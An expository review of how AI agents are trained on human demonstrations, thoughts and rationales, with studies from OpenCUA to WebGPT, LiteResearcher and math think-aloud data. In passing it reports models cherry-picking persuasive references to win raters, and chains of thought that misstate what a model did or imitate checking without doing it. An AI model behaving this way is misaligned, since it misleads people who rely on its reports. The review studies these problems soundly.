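Wang and colleagues tested their agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks. Agents trained on the actions alone, using about 27,000 recordings including some that were not released, succeeded on 4.4 per cent of tasks. The full method, which added thoughts to the actions, reached 18.5 per cent with about the same number of recordings. But it also changed how much of the history the agent saw and what other data it trained on, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the thoughts.

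The ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, are more informative.

| What changed | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Short thoughts, then longer ones that also reflect on errors | 11.5% → 15.3% |
| Training on one format of thought, then on a mixture of three | 13.1% → 18.5% |
| At work, the agent writes only a short description of its action | 16.9% |
| At work, it writes a thought first | 18.5% |
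| At work, it describes the screen and then writes a thought | 17.6% |

These experiments compare different kinds of thought and don't test leaving thoughts out. Some of the differences are also small. The gap between 16.9 and 18.5 per cent is about six tasks, and the agent's results varied a good deal between attempts. Even with random sampling switched off, it solved 20.1 per cent of tasks on one attempt and 38.6 per cent at least once in 16 attempts, because details such as the date on the computer changed what it did. The gain from longer thoughts, about 14 tasks, is more convincing but comes from a single comparison.

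OpenCUA's largest model later scored 45.0 per cent on a corrected version of the test. That model was about ten times the size of the one in the ablations and was trained on more data, including 8,000 runs by other AI systems, so its score doesn't measure how much the thoughts helped.

Fan and colleagues found a smaller gain. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 5,000 steps with added rationales before its main training. It then matched the recorded action on 62.9 per cent of about 1,200 test steps, compared with 60.3 per cent without the extra stage. That gap could be chance, although scores on other tests also rose by a point or two. The comparison model did not get an equal amount of extra training without rationales, so the improvement may have come partly from the additional training itself. Fan and colleagues call their main training reinforcement learning, but it rewards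 the model for matching the person's action, so it is still a form of copying.

*UI-Mate* scored 77.0 per cent on the corrected OSWorld. Its developers collected human recordings to fill gaps in a much more automated process. The agent also trained on successful runs by other agents, and then on its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Human recordings can therefore be part of a strong system, but the score doesn't show how much they contributed.

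The two teams disagree about whether an agent should reread its earlier thoughts. Wang and colleagues found that keeping them in the history brought no benefit and might introduce false information, so their agent sees only short descriptions of its past actions. Tencent's team found that keeping them raised the success rate by 3.43 percentage points after imitation training, apparently because the agent kept better track of information across programs. Research also requires remembering information from earlier pages, so a research agent's thoughts may be worth keeping, provided somebody checks them for claims the pages don't support.

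### The Visible Thoughts Project

Before language models could write such thoughts cheaply, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, tried paying people to write them. MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project with a budget of 1.2 million dollars. It asked writers to play the dungeon master, who describes the world of a text adventure and decides what happens in it, and to write down their thinking before each reply.

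One sample begins with a student who hears a shout at a magical academy under attack by zombies. The thoughts establish that the shout came from an aggressive fire mage called Morven, that the player's roommate will recognise the voice, and that the roommate doesn't know about the zombies. After these thoughts, the roommate says that it sounds like Morven. A complete story would have about 1,000 steps, averaging 250 words of thought each. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write a story, and offered $20,000 each for the first ten. That is $20 a step, over 600 times what OpenCUA paid for its shorter, machine-written thoughts.

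MIRI wanted thoughts that helped to produce the story, not explanations of it. It planned to train a model to write a thought and then continue the story from it. If someone changed the thought, the story should change to match. A rationale added after an action can't pass this kind of test when it is written, because the action is already fixed. But a model trained on such rationales could later pass the test if it learns to choose its actions based on its thoughts.

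In March 2023 MIRI replaced the 20,000-dollar prizes with a rate of ten dollars a step, and in May 2024 it closed the project. It had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it. "Neither hope played out," according to MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter*, and meanwhile the field had moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. The project shows that commissioning thoughts from people is slow and expensive, but it doesn't show whether such thoughts make better training data.

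### Working backwards from the answer

Writing reasons for a known answer is an older practice than OpenCUA. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an early method, STaR, in which a model sees the correct answer to a problem, writes a rationale for it, and trains on that rationale. Writing the rationale after seeing the answer is acceptable as long as the reasoning is sound and the model can use it on new problems.

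The same is true of Joan's click. If task force reviews are usually a good place to start, the added rationale is more useful for training a model than her real reason, because the added rationale relies on words that were on the screen.

If nothing on the screen justifies an action, a model asked to explain it may invent a reason. Suppose a medical librarian uses a website without checking who runs it, because she has relied on it for years. The model might write, "The site looks professional and lists its references, so it is probably reliable." A training example made from the librarian's good decision would then teach judging websites by their appearance, which is how many of the students in Wineburg and McGrew's study went wrong.

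Knowing the answer can also make the reasoning too confident. Much of the evidence comes from a related method called self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and training moves its word choices closer to those of the teacher, which sees extra information such as the solution.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this method, reports that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. Copying this teacher lowered the scores of models that reason at length before answering by up to 17 per cent of their original value, while the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models may have done worse because they had learned to pause and reconsider, and lost the habit. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) adds that the teacher's extra information usually comes from successful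 attempts, so the student learns to expect success.

Something similar could happen with added rationales. OpenCUA's training skips the steps that the reflector marks as wrong, so nearly every thought the agent copies justifies a correct action. In one run that Wang and colleagues published, an agent had to install a browser extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right settings page, then left for the online store because that seemed "the most logical next step". It tried to sign in, reconsidered, and eventually found the right switch. The reflective thoughts were meant to teach this kind of recovery, but the agent had sounded just as sure when it was wrong.

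Models sometimes mention the hidden information explicitly. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by self-distillation began to refer to a "reference solution" that they could not see. These references became increasingly common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then fell. By contrast, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that words like "hint" and "secret" became more common in the training traces, but not noticeably in the model's work when it no longer had the extra information. Searching for such words would miss subtler leaks, though, such as a thought that expresses certainty that a page will name the trial's sponsor before anyone has opened the page.

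A developer can test how much a model's rationale depends on the answer it was given by giving it a false one, such as saying the person chose result 4 when they chose result 6. If the model argues equally well for both, its rationale contains little information about why anyone would prefer result 6. The developer could also have a model write the thought before seeing the person's action, and keep the thought only if it leads to that action. This would discard many of the choices that are hardest to explain, so the discarded steps need checking too.

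### What the person knew

A better rationale can't fix the underlying problem, which is that people act on things the model never sees. Call the visible situation *s* and the person's private knowledge *z*. The person chooses an action using both. The model sees only *s*, and with enough examples it learns the average over everything people might have known:

p(*a* | *s*) = Σ p(*a* | *s*, *z*) p(*z* | *s*)

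Here p(*z* | *s*) is the share of people in situation *s* who have knowledge *z*, and p(*a* | *s*, *z*) is how often those people take action *a*. Suppose one person in ten has seen the leaflet, and 90 per cent of those who have seen it click on the Canadian review, while 20 per cent of the others do. The model learns to click with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27 per cent, which matches neither group's behaviour.

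A person's private knowledge may come from years of experience or from something they saw a few minutes earlier. OpenCUA's agent sees three screenshots and short descriptions of its previous actions. A person may still be acting on a warning about a source that they read ten steps ago, after it has disappeared from the agent's view. Increasing the number of screenshots from one to three clearly improved the agent, but increasing it to five helped little more.

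Two studies suggest how much of people's behaviour the visible record leaves unexplained. *ThoughtTrace* asked language models to predict a user's next message in a conversation. Adding the user's annotated thoughts raised the average similarity between the predicted and real messages from 21.6 to 30.6, although some thoughts may have nearly stated the next message. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems predict 1,208 human actions from OpenCUA's recordings. An ordinary agent told to behave like a user predicted 53.7 per cent exactly, and one with separate components for memory and the user's state of mind predicted 59.8 per cent. Some of the incorrect predictions were probably equally good ways of doing the task.

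Averaging can produce behaviour that makes no sense for anyone. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the student can see only a short distance. In the student's examples, the teacher goes left and right equally often, so the student chooses a direction at random at every step until an end comes into view. If the corridor runs ten squares each way and the student can see one square ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with nine if the student picked one direction and kept to it.

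*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that when an expert has information the learner lacks, the expert's demonstrations leave out the exploring that the learner would need to do. For example, a teacher who already knows where the goal is never shows the student how to look for it. In research, the missing exploration is often checking a source, which the expert skips because they already know the source.

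### Taking its own choices as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that hidden information causes a further problem after the model has acted. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, opens either box with equal probability. But once it has chosen a box, it predicts with certainty that it will win. Every box the expert opened had the prize inside, and the model treats its own guess as if it were the expert's informed choice.

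They also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The model copied an expert who knew which machine was best and usually played it. In two of three runs, the model settled mainly on a bad machine, because it took its own earlier choices as a sign that the machine was good. When the researchers had it learn only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three runs.

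An AI research assistant could make the same mistake. In the recordings, the librarian skips the check only when she knows a site is good, and then cites it with confidence. A model trained on these recordings learns that a skipped check is always followed by a confident citation. If it skips a check by chance, it then cites the site with confidence, whether or not the site is good.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." By reasons they mean the facts the expert acted on, which a plausible explanation written afterwards may leave out. They add that the problem of hidden facts is negligible when the model's observations reveal them. A language model has read about many well-known websites, so it may recognise some that the librarian knows, but probably not the small specialist sites she relies on.

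The model can also learn from corrections. Ortega and colleagues propose letting it act during training while an expert says what they would have done at each point. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) found that models trained this way could work out the hidden information from what happened earlier, and came close to the expert's performance. Models trained only on recordings matched the expert in some conditions and failed badly in others. But corrections wouldn't teach the assistant when to check a source if the librarian still said "no need" for every site she knew.

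### A hundred websites

Suppose an expert visits 100 websites, recognises 70 as reliable, and checks the other 30, of which 20 turn out to be unreliable. If the model can't tell familiar sites from unfamiliar ones, it learns to check 30 per cent of all sites. Even if every check gives the right answer, the model misses 70 per cent of the unreliable sites.

Now suppose a developer asks the expert to explain each decision, and the expert also checks half of the familiar sites to give a better reason than "I know this one", bringing the total to 65 checks. A model trained on these sessions checks 65 per cent of all sites and misses 35 per cent of the unreliable ones.

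| | Sites checked | Unreliable sites missed | Reliable sites checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, working as usual | 30 | 0 of 20 | 10 |
| Model trained on the usual work | 30 | 14 of 20 | 24 |
| Expert, asked to explain | 65 | 0 of 20 | 45 |
| Model trained on the explained work | 65 | 7 of 20 | 52 |

Asking the expert for explanations made the recording less natural and led to 35 wasted checks. In this case, though, reactivity improved the training data. Although the resulting assistant is slower, it misses half as many bad sources.

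The table applies to a model that decides at random whether to check each site, using the probabilities it learned. Developers often have a model always take its most probable action instead, as Wang and colleagues did when testing theirs. The model trained on the expert's usual work would then never check a site, since not checking has a probability of 70 per cent, and it would miss all 20 unreliable ones. The other model would check every site and miss none.

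Thinking aloud doesn't solve the problem by itself, even though an expert who says "I know this one" puts the private knowledge into the recording. The model still has to generate those words at the right times. If it can't distinguish familiar sites from unfamiliar ones, it will learn to output "I know this one" for about 70 per cent of sites and then skip the check. Anyone reading its chain of thought would wrongly believe that it had recognised the site.

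The developer can instead give the model what the expert knew. For example, the developer can ask the expert to list the sites they trust, then show the model that list both in training and in use. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* cites a study of self-distillation which found that extra information helped when it was a rule that applied to every problem, and failed when it was the answer to a single problem. By the same logic, the model should learn "look up any site that isn't on the list" more easily than a series of unexplained decisions about particular sites.

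If the expert can't write such a list, the developer can ask them to work as though they had never seen any of the sites before. Those recordings would be a poor guide to how experts normally do research, and the developer should label them as such. But they would give the model examples of how to check an unfamiliar source, and a model that can open and read a page in seconds has time for many more checks than a librarian does.

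## What models learn from human research traces

Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT, the browsing model that OpenAI described in 2021, on recordings of people browsing, then measured how much it improved when they added other kinds of training. WebGPT is therefore still worth studying, although it is far behind today's research assistants. The developers of several research agents in 2026 used no recordings of people, relying instead on traces that other models had written and, in one case, on rewards for right answers.

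### Teaching GPT-3 to use a browser

GPT-3, the language model that Nakano and colleagues started from, could write fluent answers but had not learned the commands for their text-only browser. The browser accepted only a few commands, such as searching, clicking a link, finding a phrase on the page and quoting a passage. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the text on the screen and its past actions, and had to reply with one command. After collecting quotations, it used them to write an answer.

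The demonstrators used a version with buttons that showed them nearly the same information as the model would get and offered nearly the same commands. This largely kept them from acting on displayed information that the model would never see, though they could still act on what they already knew.

The demonstrators were contractors, usually with a university degree, and most of their questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The 6,209 demonstrations took about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. Five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the project's data, so the model may have picked up a few people's habits. Training used the contractors' commands but included no record of what they were thinking.

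The researchers then showed people pairs of model-written answers and asked which was better. They used most of the 21,500 resulting comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT researched and answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked one of the answers.

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first |
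|---|---|
| Imitation plus picking the best of 64, against imitation alone | 68% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning, against imitation alone | 58% |
| Imitation plus picking the best of 64, against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Imitation plus picking the best of 64, against the top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

These figures suggest that people would prefer answers from imitation alone to the demonstrators' answers roughly 37 per cent of the time. The reward model's scale is like chess ratings, where winning a share *p* of comparisons means a lead of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The best-of-64 version leads imitation alone by 0.75 and the demonstrators by 0.24, so imitation alone is about 0.51 behind the demonstrators.

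Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, the model would need four more doublings, to nearly 100,000 demonstrations, to match the demonstrators by imitation alone. Collecting the extra demonstrations would take over 23,000 hours. The comparisons took ten minutes each, or about 3,600 hours in all, and using them let the model outperform the demonstrators.

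The model wasn't necessarily a better researcher than the people it copied, because it had 64 attempts at each question and they had one. The raters also did no research of their own. They judged whether the references supported the answer, and Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, the model found a source and replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

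### Traces that no person made

In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the contractors with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it about 6,000 hard questions, a stored collection of 15 million web pages, and tools for searching, opening a page and finding a phrase on it. The model attempted each question 16 times and wrote out its reasoning before each action. This produced over 97,000 usable traces, some with more than 100 actions. Even at WebGPT's 15 minutes per trace, people would have needed more than 24,000 hours to record them.

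The researchers then trained a smaller model on the roughly 55,000 traces that ended in the right answer. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure facts in a fixed collection of documents, rose from 20.8 to 54.8 per cent. The teacher model scored 62.2 per cent with the same tools.

Like the librarian who skips checks on sites she knows, a model can have private knowledge. The collection included 10,000 pages that the researchers had found in advance because they contained evidence for the answers. Without these pages, the teacher almost never found the intended evidence, but it still answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly, down from 57 per cent. A student trained on the new traces scored only 6.35 per cent on the test. Li and colleagues conclude that the collection has to contain the answers. Another possibility is that the teacher answered many questions from memory,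 and the student copied its searches without having its knowledge.

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) used model-written traces only for the first stage of training. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate Tongyi DeepResearch, a much larger research agent. After this stage, the small model scored 55.6 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, while the larger agent scored 70.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised the small model's score to 71.3 per cent.

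In this second stage the model tried each question eight times. Training made the actions in an attempt more or less likely depending on how the attempt compared with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Qu and colleagues therefore kept only the questions the model answered correctly between one and seven times out of eight. They also moved to harder questions as the model improved.

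This formula doesn't include the recorded actions, so the model could depart from what its teacher had done. During training it began to open more pages and send more searches at once. In one test it had to name an author from six clues about her life. It ruled out more than 20 people, then searched for the oddest clue, a childhood nightmare about a wolf, and found the author in an interview. The search took 140 steps, and few paid demonstrators would have kept going that long.

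Model-written traces can also contain bad reasoning, even when the final answer is marked correct. *DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected traces from Tongyi DeepResearch on 9,000 questions, using about 200 dollars in search fees and 8,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. About 56 per cent of the traces ended in the right answer. In one example trace, the question asks for a library in a city that was divided during the Cold War. The agent finds that parts of a biblical manuscript are in Leipzig, decides that Leipzig "fits the 'divided' context" and stops. Leipzig was in East Germany, but the divided city was Berlin. The official answer is also the library in Leipzig, so this trace would pass a check of its final answer, and training on it would reward the agent for explaining away a clue that didn't fit.

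### Spoken and written mathematics

These research-agent projects didn't test human traces against model-written ones. Two experiments with competition mathematics come closer, and at first sight they disagree.

For *REL* (Simonds, Lau and Bandi, 2024), Toby Simonds talked while solving problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and software transcribed what he said. In one problem, a frog jumps along lily pads numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Simonds first thinks there are only three lily pads, but corrects himself. He then recognises a type of problem he knows how to solve, and wonders whether there is a simpler way.

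Two language models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, expanded each transcript, with instructions to keep the general approach but add more brainstorming, reflection and checking. When Simonds had made a mistake, the model kept it, added a remark such as "Ah, I see I've made a mistake here", and continued with reasoning from the official solution. People then edited the text because the checks the models added tended to be superficial.

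Training GPT-4o mini on 100 of these worked solutions raised its score on the 2024 competition from 6.66 to 18.89 per cent. Training it on official solutions, even 1,000 of them, produced scores of 4 to 6 per cent. Official solutions go straight to the answer, and the model trained on them showed less and less of its working. The model trained on the expanded speech wrote answers more than twice as long as before.

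In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 problems and write out their thinking in great detail, without imitating the style of AI models. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems. The model did badly, so they revised the solutions three times.

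| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.51% |
| Second version, with labelled stages such as "But wait..." | 5.04% |
| Third version, with simple special cases added | 3.88% |
| Fourth version, with steps in the order someone might discover them | 4.47% |
| Fourth version after a language model edited it | 7.82% or 10.03%, depending on the instructions |
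| 50 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length | 19.29% |

The same model scored 5.38 per cent when shown 20 of QwQ's traces as examples, without training. Training it on the first version of the volunteers' solutions gave a barely higher score, and training it on the other three unedited versions gave lower scores.

### Was it the speech?

Live speech may work as training data where reconstructed reasoning fails. Simonds recorded his thoughts as they came. The volunteers probably worked out many of their solutions before writing them down, and people who describe their thinking afterwards leave things out and tidy up the rest. Du and colleagues suspect this was part of the problem. In their example, a model finds that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that the third matches them, and concludes that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows the answer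 tends to state it before justifying it.

The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

| | Simonds and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the solutions | One person, also the study's first author | A group of volunteers |
| Editing by language models | All of the examples | None in the four human versions |
| Number of examples | Up to 100 | 50 |
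| Source of the training problems | The competition used in the test | An online forum |
| Model trained | GPT-4o mini, a finished chat assistant | Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without that finishing |
| Test | 30 problems, three attempts each | 256 problems, 64 attempts each |

The editing is the most serious of these differences. When a language model edited the volunteers' fourth version, accuracy rose from 4.47 to as much as 10.03 per cent, with no speech involved. One of the models that expanded Simonds's transcripts was o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. The expanded text may therefore have contained some of o1-mini's reasoning patterns, even though OpenAI hid its full chain of thought. Training a model on the raw transcripts would have shown how much the editing contributed.

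Some evidence suggests that the speech contributed too. Simonds and colleagues found that language models wrote only shallow imitations of exploring a problem when they had no human transcript to work from. Their trained models tried a simpler case first, or used trial and error, only if the human examples included these strategies. But these observations come from reading the models' output, not from a controlled comparison.

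The number of people who write the solutions may also matter, because one person's solutions are more consistent in style than a group's. Du and colleagues think that 50 examples in mixed styles were hard to learn from. QwQ's traces were consistent and came from the same model family as the model being trained, which may have made them easier to copy. The choice of model to train also made a large difference, as two smaller Qwen models gained little or nothing from QwQ's traces.

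The gain from speech is also based on very few problems. On average, GPT-4o mini went from solving two of the 30 to between five and six. Simonds and colleagues describe the test inconsistently. In one place and in their graph, they date the problems to 2024, but elsewhere they date them to 2023 or earlier, the same years as the training problems.

The fourth version of the volunteers' solutions partly tested the reconstruction theory by putting the steps back into a natural order. It scored lower than the first version, which counts a little against the theory, but reordering can't restore dead ends that people forgot or never wrote down. A better test would have the same people solve some problems aloud and write up others afterwards, then train one model on each unedited set.

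### Wrong answers and wrong steps

Developers usually throw away traces that end in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues trained a model on 50 of QwQ's wrong solutions, and it scored 21.21 per cent, slightly more than with 50 right ones. In web research, Li and colleagues got 55.06 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus by training only on failed traces, compared with 54.81 per cent by training only on successful ones. Both teams think that a failed attempt can still contain good examples of how to work.

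Yet Simonds and colleagues found that training on human slips in algebra led models to make mistakes in calculations they had previously done correctly, so the researchers removed those slips from the training data. The findings are compatible if the quality of the steps matters more than the result. A trace can have fifty sound steps and still fail because the needed page was missing, whereas a slip in algebra is itself a bad step that the model learns to produce.

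These results suggest checking the individual steps in recordings of people before discarding whole sessions. If Joan runs out of her ten minutes while looking for who paid for the trials, her session may still be worth keeping. If she gives the right answer after misreading twelve successes in 23 trials as a coin toss, someone should at least remove that remark. OpenCUA skips the wrong steps and keeps the rest of the session, which fits these results well.

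Phrases that people associate with careful thought seem to matter less. Deleting "but wait" and similar expressions from QwQ's traces lowered the result only slightly, from 19.29 per cent to 18.70. Developers who select human recordings for audible hesitation could therefore be selecting for the wrong trait.

### The same problems, solved by people and models

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compares 1,346 think-aloud transcripts with 450 traces from 15 language models on the same 30 problems. The researchers listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step or going back to an earlier one. GPT-4.1 then scored each trace from 0 to 2 on how clearly each element was present.

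Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Two were more common in people's: judging what one knows and can do, and taking account of the circumstances, including other people. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because people who think aloud don't mention steps that practice has made automatic.

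For a developer, the more useful difference is how people and models reason when they get something wrong. People became less coherent, with their average score for logical coherence falling from 1.81 in correct attempts to 1.02 in wrong ones, and they talked slightly more about the limits of what they knew. The models' wrong attempts still read coherently but contained little checking, for which the average score fell from 0.79 in correct attempts to 0.21 in wrong ones. Someone who reads an assistant's chain of thought for signs of trouble should probably look for missing checks, because faulty reasoning may still read coherently.

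Models also tended to start building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. Successful attempts, by both people and models, began by identifying the important facts and constraints. The researchers turned such patterns into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to set out the competing positions, think of ways to resolve them, and then follow each one to its consequences. The strongest models improved by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas, although weaker models got worse. Developers may therefore get an assistant partway to following a good procedure by describing it, without training on traces.

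Models are poor at simulating how people think aloud. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with a computer tutor. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark and asked for the next one. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked out a full solution. Its remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem made it sound even less like a student.

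GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often the students would get steps right. They got about 36 per cent right, while the model's average prediction was 69 per cent, or 83 per cent when it had more information. A smaller model showed the same bias. Borchers and colleagues tested the models only by prompting them, and suggest that training on real think-aloud transcripts might help.

These results are a warning about adding model-written rationales to training data, even though a research assistant doesn't need to sound like a struggling chemistry student. If a developer has a model fill in what Joan was thinking, the model will probably write a fluent argument where she had an incomplete thought, and the training data will lose her uncertainty. Recordings of real people are also hard to replace if the assistant has to predict where its users will get confused.

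### Supervising the process or the outcome

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who were building the research assistant Elicit at the non-profit Ought, argued that developers should supervise how an AI system reaches its answers, not just reward good outcomes. Human traces appeal to people who hold this view because the traces show a process that others can follow and correct.

The case for human research traces is strongest where nobody can check the answer. Qu and colleagues' data includes a question about how many stations a section of the Edmonton tram network had when it opened. A program can mark the answer to that, but not to Joan's question about whether gut bacteria affect mood. A developer can still check whether the assistant opened the trials it cites, read who paid for them and reported the results accurately. Such steps can indicate whether an answer is likely to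 be right. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents that opened at least one page with the needed evidence answered correctly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those that never did.

Rewarding a model for its answers can also teach it to please the raters. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other on 73 per cent of comparisons, so even honest ratings were noisy, and a model could win comparisons with references that were persuasive but not representative.

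However, training on human traces is a weak kind of process supervision. The model learns to imitate good and bad steps alike, and nothing guarantees that its answer depends on the steps it writes. Simonds and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 worked solutions generated by their larger model, then asked it how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". It brainstormed three methods, spelled out the word, counted two, then double-checked and confirmed that count, although the correct answer is three. The model had learned to imitate the appearance of checking, and a reader who trusted its written steps would have been more misled than by a wrong answer alone.

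The opposing view is that models trained on human traces also learn human limits. Nakano and colleagues thought that training on demonstrations alone was unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. The usual modern example is DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that, according to Qu and colleagues, showed that rewards for checkable answers were enough to produce behaviour such as verifying results and backtracking. If a model can learn this behaviour without demonstrations, a developer has less reason to pay for human ones, which also contain people's short cuts and tendency to stop early.

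Training with rewards also avoids the problem of private knowledge. When a model learns from its own attempts, the ones that skip necessary checks produce more wrong answers, and training makes those attempts less likely. The model can therefore learn how much checking it needs given what it knows, which a recording of someone else can't show.

This argument depends on questions whose answers a program or a careful judge can mark. The evidence favours training with rewards on such questions, since LiteResearcher gained nearly 16 percentage points from it and caught up with its teacher. But an assistant trained only on such questions might learn to treat every question as a search for one hidden fact, whereas Joan's question requires weighing conflicting trials and saying how uncertain the result is.

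A developer can combine training methods. WebGPT and LiteResearcher both began with imitation and then used judgements of the model's own answers. For open questions, experts could grade individual steps in the assistant's work, and recordings of good researchers would help set the grading criteria. The fact-checkers' habit of leaving an unfamiliar site to find out who runs it is a good candidate. The assistant could then find its own way to meet those criteria.

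### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trained research assistants on matched silent, think-aloud and explained sessions. WebGPT's demonstrations contain no thoughts, the mathematics experiments involve no web research, and the newer research agents learned from other models. It is therefore unknown whether the ways recording changes people's work make a trained assistant better or worse.

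A collector could give similar people the same questions and randomly assign them to work silently, think aloud or explain their choices, with the same logger running. Training the same base model on different versions of the data would separate effects that are easily confused.

| Train one model on | Train another on | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent sessions | Think-aloud sessions with the words removed | Whether talking changed people's actions in a way that matters |
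| Think-aloud sessions with the words removed | The same sessions with the words | What the spoken thoughts add |
| Think-aloud sessions with the words | The same sessions with a model's added rationales instead | Whether people's own thoughts are better than invented ones |
| Think-aloud sessions with the words | Explained sessions with the words | Whether asking for reasons helps overall |

Each pair should contain the same number of sessions, and graders should not know which model wrote which answer. They should grade the steps as well as the answers.

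The differences might be small. Doubling the number of WebGPT's demonstrations produced a gain equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. If spoken thoughts helped as much, a study would need about 1,900 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. At ten minutes per comparison, as in WebGPT, grading would take more than 300 hours for each row of the table.
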